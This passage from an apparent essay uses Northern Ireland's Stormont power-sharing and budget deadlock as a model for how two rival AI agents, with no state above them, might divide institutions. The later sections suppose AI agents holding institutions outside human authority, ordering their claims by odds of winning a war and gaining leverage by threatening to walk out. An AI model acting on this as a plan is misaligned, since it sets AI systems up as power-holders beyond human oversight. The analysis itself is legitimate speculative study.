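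Northern Ireland might not have been more stable without the joint office, because either side might have rejected the whole arrangement if it had no veto over the other. Denmark's four largest cities share out executive posts by the same rule, and Copenhagen has done so since 1938. Their councils elect a mayor by simple majority, and there is no second leader who can force the mayor out. O'Leary and colleagues conclude that the system has generally worked well in Aarhus. But Danish parties don't disagree about which country their cities belong to, so this is weak evidence about how the system would work between bitter rivals.

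The threat of another collapse remains. In a poll that Slugger O'Toole reported in November 2026, 49% of unionists wanted the deputy First Minister to resign in order to remove the First Minister, and 43% opposed this.

The shared budget can cause deadlock even when nobody resigns. In late November 2026, the Executive still had no budget for the year that began in April. The UK government had offered about £1.5 billion over three years, while O'Dowd wanted that much for the current year alone. Departments were spending at 95% of the previous year's level, and their legal authority to spend was due to run out in January.

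People disagree about whether rivalry within the Executive was to blame. In October, a UK minister called Sinn Féin and the DUP's failure to agree a budget "beyond alarming", according to The Irish Times' *Failure by Sinn Féin and DUP to agree Stormont budget ‘beyond alarming’* (2026). A month later, Slugger O'Toole's *The Budget deadlock. Are they bluffing or going for bust* (2026) described the parties as apparently united against London.

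### Rivals without a state above them

Two AI agents could share out institutions by taking turns to pick, but they would have no election to set the order. They could base the order on their odds of winning a war, if they agreed on those odds. They might be much better than political parties at predicting each other, which would worsen the problems with planning ahead. They should therefore allow trades after the picking, though an agent with cyclic preferences would need protection against a money pump.

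The biggest difference is that Northern Ireland is under the authority of a larger state. The UK government cancelled a one-sided result, extended deadlines and helped pay for the deals that ended both collapses. In November 2026, it was preparing to set the budget itself if the Executive couldn't. When the parties stopped cooperating, neither side had to raise an army, and schools and hospitals stayed open.

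This help makes a collapse less harmful, but it may make one more likely, because a party can walk out without losing much. The dominant parties don't seem to face consequences for failing to improve people's lives, according to the Institute for Government's *Northern Ireland’s “government in name only” is failing to deliver*. Two AIs with nobody to step in would both lose more from a collapse, so they would have more reason to avoid one. But an agent that could survive a collapse better than its rival could demand more by threatening to leave.

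The agents can reduce this danger by dividing as many functions as possible, so that a refusal hurts mainly the agent that refuses. For the functions they have to share, they could agree in advance on a default for when they can't decide, such as automatically continuing last year's budget. The Executive's departments have a temporary version of this, but the agents would need one that lasts and works without a government in London.
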